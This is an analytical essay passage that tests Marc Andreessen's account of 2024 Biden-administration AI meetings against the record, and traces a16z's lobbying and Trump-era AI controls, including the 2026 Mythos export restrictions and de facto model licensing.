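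Zients and Sullivan would both fit Andreessen's description to Douthat of "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core". Raimondo fits less well, because she ran a separate department and Horowitz calls the official who talked about physics "he". Many other men remain possible. Andreessen also complained to Weiss about young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood", which doesn't sound like Zients or Sullivan, though he may have meant the administration in general. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody outside the meetings knew whom he had met or how those people would remember them.

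Even Power Line (2024), a conservative blog friendly to Andreessen, found the Rogan account "not at all clear" on whether someone from the administration had really laid out such a plan, and thought it improbable. The Washington Examiner's columnist conceded that Rogan asked very few follow-up questions, but still declared the story credible because she thought Democrats corrupt in general.

### What officials and rivals have said

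Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, would surely have been one of the two or three. Altman told Weiss soon afterwards that he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies where nobody proposed limiting AI to a few of them, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. He was not in Andreessen's meetings, and he would hardly want to confirm a plan that stood to benefit OpenAI. But he was about to give $1 million to Trump's inauguration and had no obvious reason to protect Biden. The government would also have found it hard to carry out such a plan without telling the chosen companies.

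Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was better placed to deny the story. Ezra Klein asked him about it on his New York Times podcast in early 2025, and Buchanan avoided a yes or no answer, according to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*. If Buchanan knew the story was false, he could have said so, but he may not have been at the meetings, and former officials often decline to discuss private ones.

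Three days before he left office, Sullivan also compared AI with nuclear weapons. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI, unlike atomic weapons, space or the internet, had developed in private companies, outside government and security clearances. So a senior official who had met the founders did think about AI in relation to nuclear weapons, but he was contrasting the two. Whatever he may have wanted, he was describing an industry that the government did not control.

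The administration's public policy was close to the opposite of what Andreessen describes. Biden's AI order told agencies to promote competition and create opportunities for small businesses. In January 2024 the White House held a listening session on competition in AI, attended by national security staff and antitrust officials, and committed to applying antitrust law to new industries (White House, 2024). But a press release is weak evidence about a private conversation four months later, since governments don't always say the same things in private as in public.

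The NTIA's report on open-weight models is better evidence because publishing it committed the government to a policy. Raimondo's department advised against restricting open weights for the time being, roughly two months after officials had supposedly told the founders that the days of releasing code on the internet were over. An administration that had already decided to end open-source AI seems unlikely to have published that advice three months before an election. The report does fit the "if we need to" that Douthat heard, since it left open the possibility of later restrictions.

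Douthat suggested to Andreessen that the Biden administration would say it wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies. Andreessen laughed, said that this "would be great compared to what we actually got", and began his explanation with crypto.

### What the dates allow

Andreessen told Weiss that the meetings played a key part in his endorsement of Trump. The dates are consistent with this, since he met the officials in May, had dinner with Trump in early July and endorsed him on 16 July. But they are also consistent with the tax having prompted the endorsement, and at the time he called the tax the "final straw".

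The Little Tech Agenda is harder to reconcile with the later story. Andreessen and Horowitz published it on 5 July, after the meetings. They called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups but devoted only a single line to AI. If officials had told them a few weeks earlier that the government would not permit AI startups, a manifesto in defense of startups would have been the obvious place to say so.

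Andreessen told Douthat that the attack on crypto had been so odd that the firm hoped it would pass, and that it realized "we had to get involved in politics" only when the government threatened to do the same to AI. His account fits the dates if he meant Biden's order of October 2023, which came six weeks before Horowitz announced that a16z would back candidates, but not if he meant the meetings, which came five months after that announcement.

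Andreessen also told Douthat that he and Horowitz had been trying to "keep our heads down" before they went to Washington in May, but Fortune (2023) reported in July 2023 that Andreessen was spending a lot of time there talking to policymakers about AI. That month he also complained to Rogan that the government hated technology companies and wanted to damage them. The May meetings therefore at most strengthened a view he had held for a year.

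In Douthat's version, officials had promised to carry out their plan in Biden's second term. Biden left the race five days after the endorsement. Andreessen told Rogan that a Harris administration might have taken a very different approach, but that he had to assume she shared Biden's positions because she would not state her own.

### Debanking and "the Deal"

In the same interview with Rogan, he gave a different reason for the endorsement, mostly concerning crypto. He said banks had "debanked" about 30 technology founders in four years, closing their accounts or refusing to open them. He traced the practice to Operation Choke Point, an Obama-era program in which the Justice Department pressed banks over customers it considered high-risk. Under Biden, he said, the government had used the practice against crypto founders, other technology founders and political opponents, with no written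 rule and nobody to appeal to. The Washington Examiner quotes him calling this "one of the reasons we ended up supporting Trump".

This complaint is better documented than the one about AI startups. The Little Tech Agenda included it before the endorsement. In December 2024, after a lawsuit backed by Coinbase, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, released letters it had sent asking banks to pause their crypto activities. The letters mostly concern services that banks wanted to offer, so they don't show that regulators had anyone's personal account closed. Andreessen's own example was weaker, because he described a marijuana dispensary that could not get an account in 2012, and banks avoid dispensaries mainly because marijuana is illegal under federal law.

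Rogan asked which agencies were behind the campaign against technology companies. Andreessen first named the SEC, which he said had "tried to kill crypto", then the regulators of competition, commodities and drones. The only agency he named on AI was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he said had volunteered to regulate it. The crypto cases made his fear for AI much more convincing.

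Andreessen's broadest grievance was that Democrats had broken what he calls "the Deal". He told Rogan that under Bill Clinton, a founder could start a company, create jobs, get rich, give the money away and be thought a hero. Over the past 15 years or so, he said, Democrats had come to see technology as harmful, businesspeople as bad and finally even philanthropy as suspect. He told Douthat that young people had "turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way", as quoted in *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*. In *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy*, the economist Krugman argues instead that Biden was trying to subject technology to the same oversight as other industries, and that its leaders were outraged because they still thought themselves special.

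Resentment of this kind could explain why Andreessen was ready to believe the worst of the officials he met, but it explains less well why he changed sides in 2024. When he told Rogan how he was "radicalized", his example was the abuse that Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan received for pledging 99 percent of their Facebook shares to good causes. He called their organization a nonprofit, but it was a limited liability company, which was one of the things critics objected to. The pledge was in December 2015, and Andreessen still supported Hillary Clinton the next year. In the openly published part of his Free Press interview, he told Weiss that Trump's rise had left him confused and that it took him six years to rebuild his view of the world.

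## What they sought and accepted under Trump, 2025 to 2026

Trump kept his promise on AI within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's AI executive order, ending its requirement that companies report large training runs. The AI Action Plan, published in July, encouraged companies to release open-weight models and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. These policies closely matched what a16z wanted. But the plan also called for the Commerce Department to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, an idea the administration took much further a year later.

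The founders gained more on crypto. Gensler left the SEC on the day of the inauguration, and within three days the agency withdrew the accounting guidance that Biden had preserved with the veto the founders complained about. The SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase in February 2025 and Binance in May. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a federal law on stablecoins (tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar), and in August he signed an order against debanking. The firm lost one fight, over who would run the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, the firm's head of crypto policy, then dropped him in the autumn after the owners of the crypto exchange Gemini objected.

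The main tax benefit for Andreessen and Horowitz was that nobody in power still wanted to tax unrealized gains. Trump's tax law of July 2025 was also generous to startups. It raised the gain that a founder or early investor can usually take tax-free on shares in a small company from $10 million to $15 million. Congress kept the carried interest rule, which lets fund managers pay the lower capital gains rate on their share of a fund's profits, even though Trump had asked to end it. The same law was worse for some of the firm's own investors, because it raised the tax on the investment income of the richest universities from 1.4 percent to as much as 8 percent.

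The election made the most difference to the firm on crypto, where actual lawsuits stopped. Biden's AI order had placed very little burden on its companies, and Congress was not going to pass the proposed tax. The founders could not have known in July 2024 how fast Trump would deliver, so these results are only a rough guide to what they had wanted most.

### The firm in Washington

Two senior people from a16z took government jobs. Sriram Krishnan, a partner, became a White House adviser on AI, working with David Sacks. Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal workforce and has little to do with AI rules.

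Andreessen sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, complains that the council lets people like him "freely lobby" for the technology industry without hiring lobbyists. The council has no power to make rules, but a16z did not depend on it for access. By February 2026, top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly called the firm before any other outsider about AI policy, according to current and former aides who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). They usually called Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist.

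### State laws and a super PAC for AI

With Biden's order gone, most of the AI rules that a16z still feared came from the states, and it wanted federal law to override them, which is called preemption. It had a reasonable argument, since a startup with ten employees will struggle to follow fifty different AI laws that Google can manage. On the firm's podcast, McCune and Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argued for rules on harmful uses of AI and against rules on developing models, much as Horowitz had in 2023.

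In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax bill. They offered no federal standard to replace them, so many areas would have had no rules written for AI. Some Republican governors and senators objected along with the Democrats, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again later that year to pass one in the annual defense bill, and failed.

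Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he told agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money, including some broadband grants, from states whose laws the administration disliked. A president can't repeal a state law, however. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought the legality of withholding the money would depend partly on the statute behind each grant program. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy on states that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs", but the firm pointed out that the policy would not override any state law.

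a16z put money behind the campaign as well. In August 2025 the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs modeled on Fairshake, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in his state. By early 2026 a16z had given the network about $25 million, roughly what it had pledged to Fairshake for the same midterm elections.

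In 2024, when the firm gave so much to the crypto committees, there was no AI super PAC for it to fund. The new giving suggests that the old imbalance reflected this lack more than indifference to AI. But the founders' priorities may also have changed. State legislators introduced far more AI bills in 2025 than in 2024, and the firm had more invested in AI by then.

### Sacks revives the story

At the end of February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service.

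In the days that followed, Sacks attacked Anthropic over its ties to the Biden administration, and Andreessen's account of the May 2024 meetings began to circulate again. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, reprinted it as a warning that had come true. This implied that Anthropic would have been one of the two or three companies Biden's officials meant to protect. But Sacks added nothing about what those officials said, so the account was no better supported in 2026 than in 2024.

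It was also an awkward time to tell the story. The story is a complaint that the government wanted to choose which AI companies would prosper, and Trump had just barred Anthropic by name from all federal work. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems the next day. Sacks could fairly answer that any customer may pick its suppliers, but that doesn't cover the Pentagon's further decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company is fighting in court.

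### The government stops a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this as a reversal, though the scheme was formally voluntary. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). An analysis on the legal website Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because he cited no statute authorizing it, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him.

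Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. In a statement reprinted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), the company said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Fable was Mythos with guardrails, and Sacks, who had recently left his White House post, argued that if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. Anthropic's customers got the models back on 1 July.

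Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reported that OpenAI had not planned the limit and added it at the White House's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished the framework Trump had ordered for such models, and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that by October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

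Conner calls the result "de facto licensing". No law requires a company to get permission, but a company that releases a powerful model without the government's agreement now knows what may happen to it. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats. Dean Ball's similar account is harder to dismiss as partisan, because he helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. Techdirt quotes him calling the arrangement a licensing regime and adding that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a license.

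Biden's officials had asked for much less. They wanted only reports and could not stop a release. If the founders opposed reporting because it might grow into licensing, they should have been alarmed in June 2026.

### How the founders reacted

Andreessen responded in June, around the time of the directive, with a long satire on X that argued against AI regulation and then for it, both in exaggerated language. In the first part, regulators crush garage startups and would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. In the second, they bring order and safety, along with an enormous compliance industry. Coinlive, relying on the Chinese crypto outlet Odaily, reported that he drew no single conclusion. He had been much harsher about Biden's reporting rule, which he said would lead to an "OPEC of AI".

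In a podcast released on 26 July, Horowitz discussed the growing push to restrict open-weight models and what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). He had the same worries in 2024, which suggests that he meant them.

Techdirt therefore exaggerated when it reported "crickets" from the two men on Trump's controls. But it also found no sign that either regretted backing him, and a satire without a conclusion is weak evidence of regret. Other opponents of AI regulation criticized Trump more bluntly. Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of such regulation, said within days of the directive that the administration's priority now seemed to be "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

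### Access or policy

Techdirt argues that the founders reacted mildly because their support for Trump was never about policy. It says they backed him because he had dinner with them and listened, while Biden would not meet them, and that they put up with controls far stricter than Biden's because Trump still takes their calls. The July 2024 podcast supports part of this. Horowitz described at length how he failed to get a meeting with Gensler, even through a former colleague of Gensler's at MIT, and both founders talked warmly about knowing Trump's family.

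The journalist Tim Miller asked Jason Calacanis, a technology investor who moves in similar circles to Andreessen and Horowitz, why Silicon Valley was so angry with Biden yet tolerated Trump's tariffs and his talk of taking a government share of AI companies. "Because Biden didn't return their calls," Calacanis answered, adding that businesspeople like a "coin-operating situation" in which they pay for access and can then shape policy. He was generalizing about Silicon Valley and said he was not giving his own belief, so his answer is weak evidence of what Andreessen and Horowitz were thinking in 2024, though it may well be true of many investors.

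Access and policy are also hard to separate, since people mostly want access in order to change policy. A venture capitalist who thinks a rule will ruin his companies will prefer the candidate who lets him say so. But access did not always get a16z the policy it wanted. Four months after Bloomberg Law described the firm as the first call on AI, the White House adopted a policy at odds with what it had been advocating for three years.

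The founders' best defense is Horowitz's statement in the endorsement podcast that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." Trump's officials acted after Anthropic had built a model that could actually hack, whereas Biden's had written a rule for dangers nobody had yet seen. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. On this view, Horowitz could accept the June controls without contradicting himself, and he had no reason in 2024 to expect them.

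This justifies acting on Mythos, but not the way the administration did it. The founders had asked for laws on harmful uses, but Commerce cut off a whole model, even for customers who used it to write code or summarize documents. The founders had also spent years attacking the SEC for punishing companies under rules it would not spell out. Axios' *AI+ Government* described Trump's approach to AI similarly, as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions against particular companies without clear rules. In 2024 the founders had warned that regulators would do to AI what they had done to crypto, and by the summer of 2026 that was a fair description of what was happening.

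The new controls fell on Anthropic and OpenAI and mostly left startups alone, although startups that had built products on Fable lost access to it overnight. A defender of Andreessen and Horowitz could cite this, but the two men attacked Biden's reporting rule even though it also spared startups. The 2026 framework covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a startup that catches up with the leaders would presumably lose its exemption.

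An order like the one of 12 June would amount to a ban on publishing open-weight models, because a company can't keep foreigners from downloading weights it has published. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch its models off and later on again. The administration had not issued such an order against an open-weight model that summer, and its Action Plan favored open-weight models, so Horowitz had some reason to argue for them in general terms and avoid a quarrel with the White House.

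It probably also mattered that the first target was Anthropic, a16z's main opponent on AI policy. Anthropic had supported California's transparency law and publicly opposed the moratorium, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group working against Leading the Future. The founders had little reason to defend it. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, since a16z owns shares in OpenAI, which the government also held back. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which, according to reports cited by Techdirt, was the only leading American developer refusing in June to let the administration vet its models. It is not publicly known whether he had any part in that refusal.

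According to the Center for American Progress, the White House was now approving the newest models one by one under a secret framework, and only a few large companies build such models. This is close to what Andreessen says Biden's officials had planned.
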